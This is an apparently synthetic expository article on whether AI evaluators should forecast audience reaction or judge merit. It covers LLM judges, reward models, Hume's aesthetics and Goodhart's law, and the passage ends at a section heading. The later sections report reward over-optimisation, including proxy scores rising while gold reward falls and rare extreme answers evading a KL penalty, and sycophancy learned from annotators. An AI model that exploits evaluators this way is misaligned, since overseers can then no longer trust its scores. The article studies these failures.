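# Predicting Audience Reaction versus Judging Merit as Targets for AI Evaluators

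## Two questions an evaluator can be asked

An AI evaluator is a system that scores or ranks items such as essays, search results, research papers or a chatbot's answers. It is usually a large language model following written instructions or a predictor trained on past examples. Evaluators replace human readers where reading everything would take too long, and their scores affect which answer a user sees and which behaviour a new model learns.

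An AI evaluator can be instructed or trained to forecast what an audience will do or say about an item (a reaction target) or to assess how good the item is by a stated standard, whatever its reception (a merit target). Both targets have proper uses. The problem is substitution, where an evaluator's scores follow audience reaction but the people who use them take them for judgements of merit.

Suppose someone gives a language model a forum post and asks, "How many votes will this get?" In a new conversation, they give it the same post and ask, "How sound is its argument?" The post is by a well-known author, attacks a popular charity, and counts one benefit twice in its central calculation. A good forecaster might predict 150 votes, which would be right if the post got about that many. A good judge of arguments might give the post three out of ten, and that score wouldn't be wrong even if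 the post got many votes. An unknown author's long correction of the calculation could deserve a nine and get only a dozen votes.

The two prompts also require different evidence. The author's name, the title and the mood of the forum that week all help with the forecast, but they don't affect whether the argument is sound. Publishing the same text a year later under another name would probably change the right forecast, but it wouldn't remove the double counting.

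Matt Brooks, Alejandro Botas and Rob Gordon ran an AI evaluation exercise on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where readers' up and down votes give each post a score called karma. Botas had language models grade about a quarter of the posts since 2024 from 1 to 10 on a list of rubrics. One rubric, Reasoning Quality, covers how sound and complete the arguments for a post's main claims are. Another output, Predicted Karma, forecasts the votes, drawing on the karma of earlier related posts.

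### LLM judges and reward models

One of the two kinds of evaluator that recur in this research is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or compare items. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied the method systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The prompt contains an instruction, a user's question and one or more answers. The model writes a short explanation, then a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. It may pick the better of two answers or declare a tie, grade a single answer from 1 to 10, or grade with a correct reference answer provided. Yan, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators*, recommends scoring answers one at a time for objective checks, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, and comparing pairs for subjective qualities such as tone or persuasiveness.

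The instruction alone does not determine what a judge's scores measure, because habits from its earlier training also affect them. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4, the strongest of their judges in 2023, to consider accuracy among other factors. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, it still accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference answer in the prompt, it did so in 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when the researchers posed them directly, so at least some of its failures occurred because the wrong answers misled it, not because it lacked the skill.

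Developers train a reward model to score outputs and use its scores to train another model. They typically build it from an existing language model by adding a final layer that returns a single number. Each training example contains a prompt, an answer that somebody preferred, and an answer that they rejected. The trained reward model then scores new answers from the second model, and reinforcement learning makes that model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

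In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models do much the same job as the metrics used to monitor a system, since both score the quality of generated text. He found that the two research communities seldom cite each other, and he thinks they repeat each other's mistakes as a result.

### What a score fitted to choices forecasts

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

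P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_a - r_b)))

If *a* and *b* have equal scores, the probability that people choose *a* is 0.5. It rises to about 0.73 if *a* scores one point more than *b*, and to about 0.88 if *a* scores two points more. Adding five to every score changes no prediction because only the differences matter, so a score of 8 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point, calling a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

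Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose 100 people compared answers a and b, and 70 chose a. The best fit puts the probability of choosing a at 0.70, so a's score must exceed b's by log(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if a were a confident answer with a wrong date and b a hesitant answer with the right one, or if the 70 people were historians who chose a because it was correct. The calculation uses only the choices, not the reasons for them, and calling the score r "quality" or "helpfulness" doesn't change that.

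*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general version. Training minimises a constant plus a weighted average, over all the pairs in the data, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probability that people choose a over b and the model's prediction of that probability. The divergence is zero only when the two are equal. If some set of scores can reproduce people's choice probabilities, a perfect fit reproduces them exactly. No set of scores can do this if, for example, a majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, so training then finds the nearest approximation to people's choices. In both cases the fitted model predicts choices, and because it works from the text of the items, it can also make predictions for pairs that nobody has compared.

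Some developers specify whose judgment a score reflects when they define it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, describes a Bradley–Terry reward model called Helpfulness, which scores the utility of a response "as judged by annotators". People can easily leave out that qualification once the score has a short name.

If annotators are competent, have time, and follow an instruction to pick the more helpful answer, then predicting their choices means predicting judgements of merit, and this may work very well. But it depends entirely on the annotators. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general treatment of the field, warns that annotators may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Annotators who enjoy agreement will likewise teach a model sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. These motives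 are not visible in the label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the training objective includes which answer won but not which of its features decided the choice.

### Where a reaction target can enter

Fitting to choices is only one route. A reaction target can enter an evaluator, or the use people make of it, at five places:

- The instruction. *ReIFE* (2024), a comparison of evaluation methods, includes the prompt of the chatbot ranking AlpacaEval, under which the judge must select the output that is best "from a human perspective".
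- The labels, meaning the recorded answers that an evaluator learns to reproduce. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers at Anthropic paired comments from the discussion site Reddit and labelled the one with more upvotes "better".
- The yardstick, meaning the outside measure against which people check an evaluator. Zheng and colleagues told their judge to evaluate quality impartially, and then validated it by its agreement with human votes.
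- The selection of outputs. In best-of-n sampling, which Dubois, Li, Taori and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, include among their methods, a program draws n answers and returns only the one that a model of people's preferences scores highest.
- The reading of the score. Gordon's writing assistant Winnow has five AI reviewers built around qualities that had correlated with karma, and a writer could easily take their feedback as a verdict on the argument alone.

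A team can instruct an evaluator to judge merit and still select it for predicting audience reaction. Suppose the team writes twenty prompts, each telling the evaluator to judge only quality, and keeps the one whose scores agree best with users' votes. The team has chosen the prompt that best predicts votes, but might in good faith describe the result as a quality score.

The yardstick is probably the easiest of the five to overlook, because evaluators are ordinarily checked against human preference. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. That test suited their stated aim of approximating human preferences, but it is a weaker test of whether the judge picks the better answer. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* refers to human annotations as "ground truth", and *When Consistency Does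 Not Mean Reliability* (2026) still treats human preference as an important reference for validating automated evaluators. In the comparison in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of the four judges favoured longer responses and the fourth did not. A single figure for agreement with people can hide such a difference.

Selection matters because it raises the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly people select items, or train a model, to score well with an evaluator. A small gap between appeal and merit does little harm when a program picks between two answers, but may do a lot when it picks from a thousand. This danger is usually discussed as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

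Audience reaction can still be a reasonable target. Dubois and colleagues wanted a cheap simulation of human annotators for research on training methods, so they set out to copy people's choices, including their inconsistency. They pooled 13 simulated annotators, told one to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones, and randomly flipped a quarter of the simulated choices for the training data. The paper presents the annotators as an imitation of people, and these features made the imitation better, although they would be defects in a judge of merit.

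### Kinds of audience reaction

A reaction target must specify which reaction to predict. Readers click after seeing little more than a title or a picture, so a click can reflect only what the item seems to promise. A vote usually follows some reading and takes very little effort. A considered rating, in which a person works through an item with a list of criteria, takes far longer, and few people will give one unpaid. A return visit may come from satisfaction or from habit. A citation comes months or years later, from an author who may have found the work useful or may be correcting it.

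Measures of audience reaction often disagree. In Botas's data, the models' quality scores correlated more with a post's karma, and their controversy scores more with its number of comments, so an evaluator that forecasts replies would favour different posts from one that forecasts votes. Even two votes in the same community can produce different results. The Forum post *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* cites Nathan Young's finding of a 0.47 correlation between posts' karma (adjusted for the general rise in karma over the years) and their rank in the Decade Review, a later vote on the Forum's older posts. Squaring that correlation implies that adjusted karma accounts for about 22% of the variation in rank.

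Vote totals also depend on the conditions of voting. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (2023), by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, with labels meant to reflect which comment is more helpful. Early comments gather votes because more people see them, so the researchers removed this distortion by using only pairs in which the later comment had the higher score. They acknowledge that voters can also see the current score and tend to add to a high one, so the totals may differ from what independent votes would have given. They also caution that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

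### What recommends each target

A forecast can be checked because the event eventually happens or fails to happen. The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate social science research, describes a plan to benchmark AI evaluators this way in its *Grant Proposal*. The evaluators would predict which tier of journal will publish a paper and what average rating human experts will give it, with a 90% interval around each prediction. If the intervals are well calibrated, about nine in ten should contain the result. Predictions about votes are even easier to check, because nobody has to read the responses to score them. The larger of two models that Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on their Reddit pairs and similar data picks the preferred response in 72.8% of test cases.

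A merit judgement answers the user's question. Someone deciding whether to rely on a study wants to know whether its methods support its result, and the journal that accepted it is at most a clue. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research using data from Unjournal.org*, the Unjournal has the language model GPT-5 Pro score papers on the criteria its human reviewers use, including the strength of the evidence, the rigour of the methods and the clarity of the writing. Checking those scores takes expert time, and experts disagree, so Yan describes the usual goal as matching the level of agreement among humans.

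Evaluators may be tested against audience reaction because it is easier to measure than merit. Botas thought the best way to validate his quality scores might be to recruit philosophers to grade the same posts with the same rubrics. He first tried the easier step of comparing the scores with karma, which he called a flawed stand-in. The scores correlated more closely with karma when they came from more capable models in the GPT-5 series or from a more careful prompt, and Botas concluded that they were tracking real quality to some extent. One reader suspected that they were picking up tone or complexity of language, which would also correlate with karma. Another noticed that a news update with job listings had received a particularly high score for epistemic quality. The correlations are compatible with either explanation, since a more capable model should also be better at recognising what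 Forum readers like. Grades from the philosophers would have been a way to test whether the scores were tracking quality or style.

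## Whether merit is anything more than an audience's verdict

Asking philosophers to grade Forum posts makes sense only if their grades count for more than the voters' reactions. Many people doubt that any expert's verdict counts for more than an audience's, at least in matters of taste. If a thousand people enjoy a song and a critic calls it bad, it isn't obvious what the critic knows that the listeners don't.

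### The case for going by reactions

In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, David Hume sets out the argument that beauty is only a matter of feeling, which he later answers. According to this argument, a feeling can't be wrong in the way a factual opinion can, because it doesn't refer to anything outside itself. A thousand people can therefore have different feelings about a poem without any of them being mistaken, whereas only one of a thousand different opinions on a factual question can be true. Looking for the poem's real beauty would then be as pointless as looking for the real sweetness of a food that tastes sweet to one person and bitter to another.

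Ducasse argued in *Tastes Cannot Be Disputed* that a connoisseur's verdict can't prove to someone who sees no beauty in an object that it is beautiful, and that anyone who does see its beauty needs no proof. If he is right, an evaluator that scores the merit of songs can only assess somebody's reactions, and with a forecast of listeners' reactions we at least know whose they are.

There is also a moral argument that ranking by merit can be paternalistic, overriding people's choices for their own good. Suppose a reading app replaces its list of popular books with the novels that a language model rates highest. A reader who wanted a thriller after work now finds a demanding family saga at the top. The reader knows how tired they are and what they enjoy, and the wrong book would spoil their evening rather than the developers'. Similar worries arise in universities. According to Public Books'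 *Do the Humanities Need Experts or Skeptics?*, the critic Michael Clune thinks that a commitment to equality has made literature professors reluctant to rank one person's judgement above another's, and he considers this a mistake.

The moral argument is more a reason to limit how people use merit scores than a reason not to produce them. Readers can still choose for themselves when a score is printed beside a title, but not when a ranking puts low-scoring books where few will find them. Using audience reaction as the target can override people's choices too. A feed that shows everyone what most people click imposes the majority's taste on the rest, and it may not match what even the majority say they want.

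### Approved because it is good

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro defines piety as what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro answers that the gods love them because they are pious. But then the acts' piety is the reason for the gods' love, so that love can't be what makes the acts pious.

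The same question applies to votes. A Forum reader who upvotes the unknown author's correction of the charity calculation would probably say they did so because it found a real mistake. It would be very odd to say that the correction found a mistake because people upvoted it. Some philosophers make the same point about art. Van der Berg's *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics* quotes David Davies, who says that understanding a painting by Turner may change the experience of looking at it, but only because the viewer now notices a value that the picture has. Someone who goes by reactions can reply that people approve of a song because it pleases them, and that it has no merit beyond that. This is plausible for ice cream and perhaps for some songs, but not for a calculation.

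Audiences also change their minds for reasons. In *Is Beauty Subjective*, PLATO, an organisation that promotes the teaching of philosophy, gives the example of Joan and Maya, who disagree about a piece of music. If Joan listens again, she may begin to hear what Maya hears. If beauty were purely subjective, neither woman would have been wrong and they would have had nothing to disagree about, although both thought they did.

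Not every change of mind is a correction. Joan might change her mind because she likes Maya, or because the tune has become familiar. Her second verdict has a better claim to be correct than her first if she can point to something in the music that she had missed.

### Hume's true judges

Hume thought that nobody believes all tastes are equal. He said that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would sound as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. He still held that beauty depends on feeling, but he gave some people's feelings more authority than others'. His standard of taste is the joint verdict of "true judges", who must meet five qualifications.

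Judges need good sense to follow how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose, and delicacy of feeling to notice small ingredients that coarser readers miss. They need practice in the particular art, and Hume advised going through any important work more than once, since a florid style can please at first but soon become tiresome. They also need to have compared many works, or they will mistake something ordinary for the best of its kind. They must be free from prejudice, which means setting aside any friendship or rivalry with the author and taking the position of the intended audience.

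Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a cask of wine and call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. The key proves that both men tasted something real, but whether a hint of leather makes wine worse still depends on what drinkers enjoy. Many verdicts likewise have a part that people can check without asking how anyone feels and a part that they can't. When a post counts a benefit twice, for example, nearly everything that matters can be checked.

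Critics have called Hume's standard circular because it defines good works as those that true judges endorse, and true judges as those who endorse good works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that more recent readers, following Peter Kivy, see a regress instead. Hume's five qualifications identify true judges without reference to their verdicts, but someone must then decide whether a given judge has delicate enough taste or has made the right comparisons. Hume regarded these as questions of fact that people could argue about like any others. He also appealed to lasting admiration. Homer pleased Athens and Rome, and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later, when fashion and envy could no longer explain it. Some researchers have since used Hume and Kant to justify citation labels, but most evaluators must give a score long before any test of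 time is complete.

It is also unclear how far true judges would agree. *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2016), a post on the blog Aesthetics Today, quotes Malcolm Budd's complaint about Hume's "blithe optimism" on this point and James Shelley's reply that true judges never disagree. Hume allowed for some blameless differences. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which preference is right. In such cases, ranking one author above another on merit is unjustified, and predicting what a particular reader will enjoy is a sensible way to choose a book for them.

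### Why follow judges one doesn't resemble?

In 2002 the philosopher Jerrold Levinson raised what he called the real problem with Hume's standard. If true judges prefer Mozart and an ordinary listener prefers Radiohead, why should the listener spend years acquiring the judges' taste? They already have music they enjoy, and telling them that Mozart is better doesn't give them a reason if "better" only means that the judges enjoy it more.

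Levinson's answer relies on masterpieces, the works that have stood the test of time. As Riggle (2013) summarises it in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, a work's value is its capacity to give rewarding experiences to ideal critics (the modern name for true judges), who have learned to appreciate masterpieces fully. Their enjoyment is then evidence of what the listener could enjoy after similar learning. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* builds on Levinson's work and makes the forecast explicit, proposing that people want a standard so they can predict which works will please them most. A merit judgement would then be a kind of reaction forecast, but of a person's considered pleasure rather than their immediate clicks.

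That forecast may be very hard to make. Kieran (2008) argues in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal* that refining someone's taste changes their character, and that appreciation depends heavily on a person's own history, so people can seldom know how their ideal counterpart would respond. Van der Berg answers that ideal critics could determine what is valuable even if nobody could consult them. This saves the theory but doesn't help anyone who needs an evaluator to produce a score.

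Other critics doubt that the listener should want the judges' taste at all. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead, meeting an ideal critic who offers him access to all the aesthetic value in the world. Oliver is tempted but fears losing his attachment to the works that matter most to him. Levinson had considered the related worry that perfected critics would all have the same tastes, and suggested that they could still choose differently among equally good works. Riggle can't see what would be wrong with everyone sincerely loving the same songs, but he thinks people are worse off when they lose a song they love.

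A more modest reply, which PopMatters attributes to the philosopher Stephanie Ross, is that a critic has to suit the person who wants advice. PopMatters adds that people already follow critics who seem to care about the same things they do. This gives an ordinary reader a good reason to listen to a critic, but it also moves the critic's job closer to predicting what that reader will like.

Levinson's problem is mostly about enjoyment and is much weaker elsewhere. Someone who reads the charity post to decide where to give wants the money to do good, so they already have a reason to care what a careful reader would find, whether or not they enjoy the same things.

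### Choosing the audience and the conditions

Hume compared beauty to colour. An object's true colour is the one it appears to have to a healthy eye in daylight, so a tomato is still red in a dark cupboard. Response-dependent accounts treat merit similarly: something is good if suitable people would approve of it under suitable conditions. On this view, a novel can be excellent even if nobody has read it, or poor even if it sells well. *Aesthetic Antirealism* (Cooke, 2003) explains that this kind of value depends on how people would respond, not on how they actually do.

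Socrates' question then applies again to the best judgements, which might either make something good or reveal that it is. A panel that meets every condition can't be wrong if its judgements make things good, but it might miss something if they only reveal what is good. Anyone building an evaluator would want to copy the panel either way, but only someone who takes the second view has a reason to keep looking for the panel's mistakes.

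The approval must also be for the right reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives the example of being lovable, which means meriting love, not merely receiving it. Nehamas (2000), in *Beauty and Judgement*, treats an aesthetic judgement as a claim that people should like a work. Being rewarded for wanting something doesn't make that thing desirable, and by the same reasoning a vote cast as a favour to the author is no evidence of merit.

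On these accounts, the choice between a reaction target and a merit target becomes largely a choice of audience and conditions. Four questions about the charity post illustrate this:

- How many people will click on the title tonight?
- How many will upvote the post after reading it?
- How many would upvote it after checking the calculation?
- How many would still approve a month later, having read the best criticism?

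All four require a forecast of approval or interest, but the author's fame should matter less and the double counting more further down the list. Predicting how informed and reflective readers will respond therefore takes nearly the same evidence as judging merit, and the two should usually agree.

Labels become scarcer further down the list, since nobody records what hurried readers would have thought if they had checked the calculation. Developers must also decide which readers count as suitable. If a developer counts only like-minded readers as "informed", the audience's verdict will reflect the developer's own opinions.

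Two methods make the choice of audience easier for outsiders to see and dispute, though neither removes it. One is Mohan Matthen's proposal, described by Van der Berg, to tie aesthetic value to the standards of the culture that produced a work instead of to one universal panel. The other, used in some ranking systems, is to look for approval from groups that usually disagree.

### When every judge forecasts the others

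A panel's agreement is good evidence only if its members have examined the item. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest, and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes described what happens otherwise. He compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the entrant whose picks come closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. A sensible entrant therefore ignores their own taste and picks the faces they expect others to pick. The others reason the same way, so everyone guesses what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and any face can win if enough entrants expect it to.

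Suppose nine reviewers grade the charity post and earn a bonus for matching the average grade. Each notices the double counting, but each expects the others to be impressed by the famous author, so all nine give it an eight. They all predict one another's grades correctly, but the grade isn't based on anything they found in the post.

Copying makes a panel less accurate even when nobody is this cynical. If nine reviewers each have a 60% chance of correctly calling an argument sound or unsound, and they work independently, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If eight of them copy the ninth, the majority is right only 60% of the time, although the panel looks unanimous. Hume's joint verdict, like a panel whose grades serve as labels, avoids this problem only if each judge responds to the work itself.

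### Where only one target fits

Sometimes people want to know the reaction itself. A publisher deciding how many copies to print needs a sales forecast, and the book's merit matters only as far as it affects sales. A comedian choosing a joke for eighty wedding guests wants to know whether they will laugh. Hume would have accepted this, because he thought that critics should judge a work by how well it serves its purpose, and that a critic from another age must imagine being in an orator's original audience. A joke meant only to amuse the wedding guests has failed if none of them laugh.

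A speech can persuade its audience with a bad argument, so a forecast of how many listeners it will win over doesn't show whether its conclusion follows from its premises.

A mathematical proof is valid if every step follows from what came before, regardless of who accepts it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it until Percy Heawood found a gap in 1890. Someone in 1880 could have correctly predicted that mathematicians would approve of the proof while wrongly judging it valid. An ideal panel of mathematicians would have rejected it, but only because the gap was already there.

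Hume trusted audiences much less with arguments than with poems. He wrote that a nation may easily be wrong about which philosopher to admire, but is never wrong for long about a favourite epic poet. Forum readers are a reasonable authority on whether the charity post's prose is a pleasure to read, but their votes can't make its calculation right.

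## Formal models of when the two targets disagree

Whether votes help someone find posts with correct calculations depends on what else attracts votes and how strongly that person selects for them. Simple mathematical models can show when ranking by popularity finds good items and when it does worse than picking at random.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people start using it to control something. Suppose the Forum's posts with the most karma have usually been its most careful ones. If the site starts paying authors by karma, they will look for other ways to get votes, and karma will become a worse guide to how careful a post is.

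*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that selecting on a proxy can fail to serve the goal. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. The highest-scoring items owe part of their score to something other than the goal, so they are usually less good than they look. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches items unlike those on which the proxy worked. Among answers of ordinary length, longer ones may be better, but that is little evidence that a fifty-page answer would be good.

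In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. For example, well-informed authors may write longer answers because they have more to say, but padding a poor answer won't make its author better informed. In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the proxy, for instance by voting from several accounts.

### Popularity as merit plus other appeal

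Suppose an item's popularity is P = M + A, where M is its merit and A is everything else that makes it appealing, such as a famous author or a catchy title. If someone picks the most popular of 100 items, how much merit is it likely to have?

Suppose that M and A each average zero, that M has a standard deviation (SD) of 1, and that the two jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best estimate of an item's merit from its popularity is then a straight line:

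E[M given P] = P × Cov(M, P) / Var(P)

Var(P) is the variance of popularity, the square of its SD. Cov(M, P) is the covariance, which is positive if better items tend to be more popular. The largest of 100 independent normal draws lies on average 2.508 SDs above the mean, so the winner's popularity averages 2.508 × SD(P). Putting that into the formula gives

average merit of the winner = 2.508 × Cov(M, P) / SD(P)

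In Case 1, merit and other appeal are independent and both have an SD of 1:

- Cov(M, P) = Var(M) + Cov(M, A) = 1 + 0 = 1
- Var(P) = 1 + 1 = 2, so SD(P) = 1.414
- average merit of the winner = 2.508 × 1 / 1.414 = 1.77

A random pick would have an average merit of 0, and selecting on merit itself would give 2.51. Selecting on popularity therefore achieves about 71% of the possible gain. But the winner's popularity averages 3.55, and only half of that is merit, so anyone who reads the popularity score as a merit score will greatly overrate the item. Selecting from a larger pool still helps. The most popular of 10,000 items has an average merit of 2.72, compared with 3.85 for the item with the most merit.

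Case 2 describes a place where careful work tends to be dull. Appeal now has an SD of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with merit, perhaps because caveats put readers off and exaggeration attracts them:

- Cov(M, A) = −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2
- Cov(M, P) = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2
- Var(P) = 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6, so SD(P) = 1.612
- average merit of the winner = 2.508 × (−0.2) / 1.612 = −0.31

The most popular item is now worse on average than one picked at random, and picking from 10,000 items lowers its average merit to −0.48. Forecasting popularity more accurately wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes a perfect forecast.

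This result requires more than a negative correlation between appeal and merit. If appeal has standard deviation s and correlation r with merit, Cov(M, P) equals 1 + rs, which is negative only when r is below −1/s. With s = 2, popularity still correlates positively with merit as long as r is above −0.5. If appeal varies no more than merit does, selecting on popularity can't do harm in this model. Hiding authors' names might therefore make a ranking by votes a useful guide to merit, if it removed enough of the variation in appeal.

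Both cases assume a normal distribution, which makes the winner's average merit move in one direction as selection gets stronger, up in Case 1 and down in Case 2. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same kind of formula for a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, and point out that this formula can't explain quality that rises and then falls.

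### Appeal with a heavy tail

Very large values are extremely rare in a normal distribution. They are much less rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, where a single extreme case can outweigh everything else. Financial returns are a standard example, and online attention may well be another.

Suppose merit is still normal and independent of appeal, but the chance that an item's appeal exceeds a is 1/a², for any a of at least 1. One item in 100 has an appeal above 10, and one in 10,000 has an appeal above 100, while merit hardly ever exceeds 4. The most popular of 100 items has an average merit of about 0.27. Picking from 10,000 items reduces this to about 0.03, because the winner is almost always an item with enormous appeal. In Case 1, going from 100 to 10,000 items raised the winner's average merit from 1.77 to 2.72.

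Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They model the proxy as true value plus an independent error and keep only items whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, raising the threshold without limit brings the average true value of the kept items back to that of the whole pool. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper bound, that average instead grows without limit.

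In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which version applies. The heavy-tailed example above fits the weak version because its winner is no worse than a random pick. Case 2 does harm without a heavy tail because merit and appeal conflict.

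Kwa and colleagues also studied a common safeguard in training language models. To keep the model from changing too much, developers subtract a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model's answers and the original model's. This may not work when the error is heavy-tailed, because a model can give ordinary answers nearly all the time and, very rarely, one with an extremely high proxy score. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence is close to zero and its answers are no more useful than before. The theorems show that such models exist, but not that training will find them.

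The researchers then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot as well. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, but those for random text scored by Starling were ambiguous. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the problem with ordinary reward models, although a reward taken directly from views or sales could be different.

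Light-tailed error doesn't ensure that strict selection finds items of high merit if the error depends on merit. In a counterexample adapted from Kwa and colleagues, items of middling merit, between −1 and 1, get a large random error, and all other items get none. The error averages zero at every level of merit, so the proxy looks unbiased. But nearly all the extreme scores come from middling items, so the average merit of the selected items can't rise much above 1 however strict the selection. A similar pattern could arise in a forum where readers reliably recognise excellent and terrible posts but vote almost at random on the rest.

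### True reward that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of over-optimisation. Human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised answers against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

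The proxy's score went on rising while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gold reward:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold reward, 1, at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 answers lowers the reward to 0.75. The researchers chose their best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimisation before the gold reward fell.

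Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, since optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the proxy's errors depend on true value, because the features that earn an answer an undeserved score may also make it worse. Both explanations could be right.

The gold reward in this experiment is a prediction of human approval rather than a measure of merit, because the model that produces it was trained on human preferences. The curve therefore shows what happens when a worse predictor of approval replaces a better one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and that their experiment leaves this gap out. If people's approval also differs from merit, the full loss could be larger than the curve shows.

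Researchers have since repeated the experiment in several forms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices as the measure of quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much additional preference data helps. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 40% over that range. Their theory assumes that rewards are normally distributed and that comparisons are chosen without knowledge of them. It treats optimisation as picking from independent draws with the help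 of noisy comparisons, much like Case 1 with limited information. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fits about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

The gold reward doesn't always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a standard KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs. The gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, but between 41% and 66% of the final gain in the proxy's score had no matching gain in gold reward. A developer who watched only the proxy would have seen its score rise steadily long after the gold reward had stopped improving.

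Stating a standard doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training against rubrics, which are explicit lists of what a good answer should contain. In one medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy's score climbed to 72%. A rubric is closer to a merit target than a vote count is, but the model that applies it still makes errors that training can exploit.

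In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories. Their gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, agreed with those votes on 79% of pairs it hadn't seen. They trained smaller judges to copy the gold judge, then used these smaller judges to train the writers. With one of them, the writer's Elo rating from the gold judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writers they trained peaked lower than those trained by judges that answered immediately. A judge's accuracy on existing items is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once a model is optimising against it.

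Stories can also earn a high gold rating while lacking variety. In one of the better-performing set-ups, 94% of the stories at the highest-rated point of training began with the same line. The gold judge compared stories two at a time, so it could not penalise an opening repeated across many stories.

### Users with two selves

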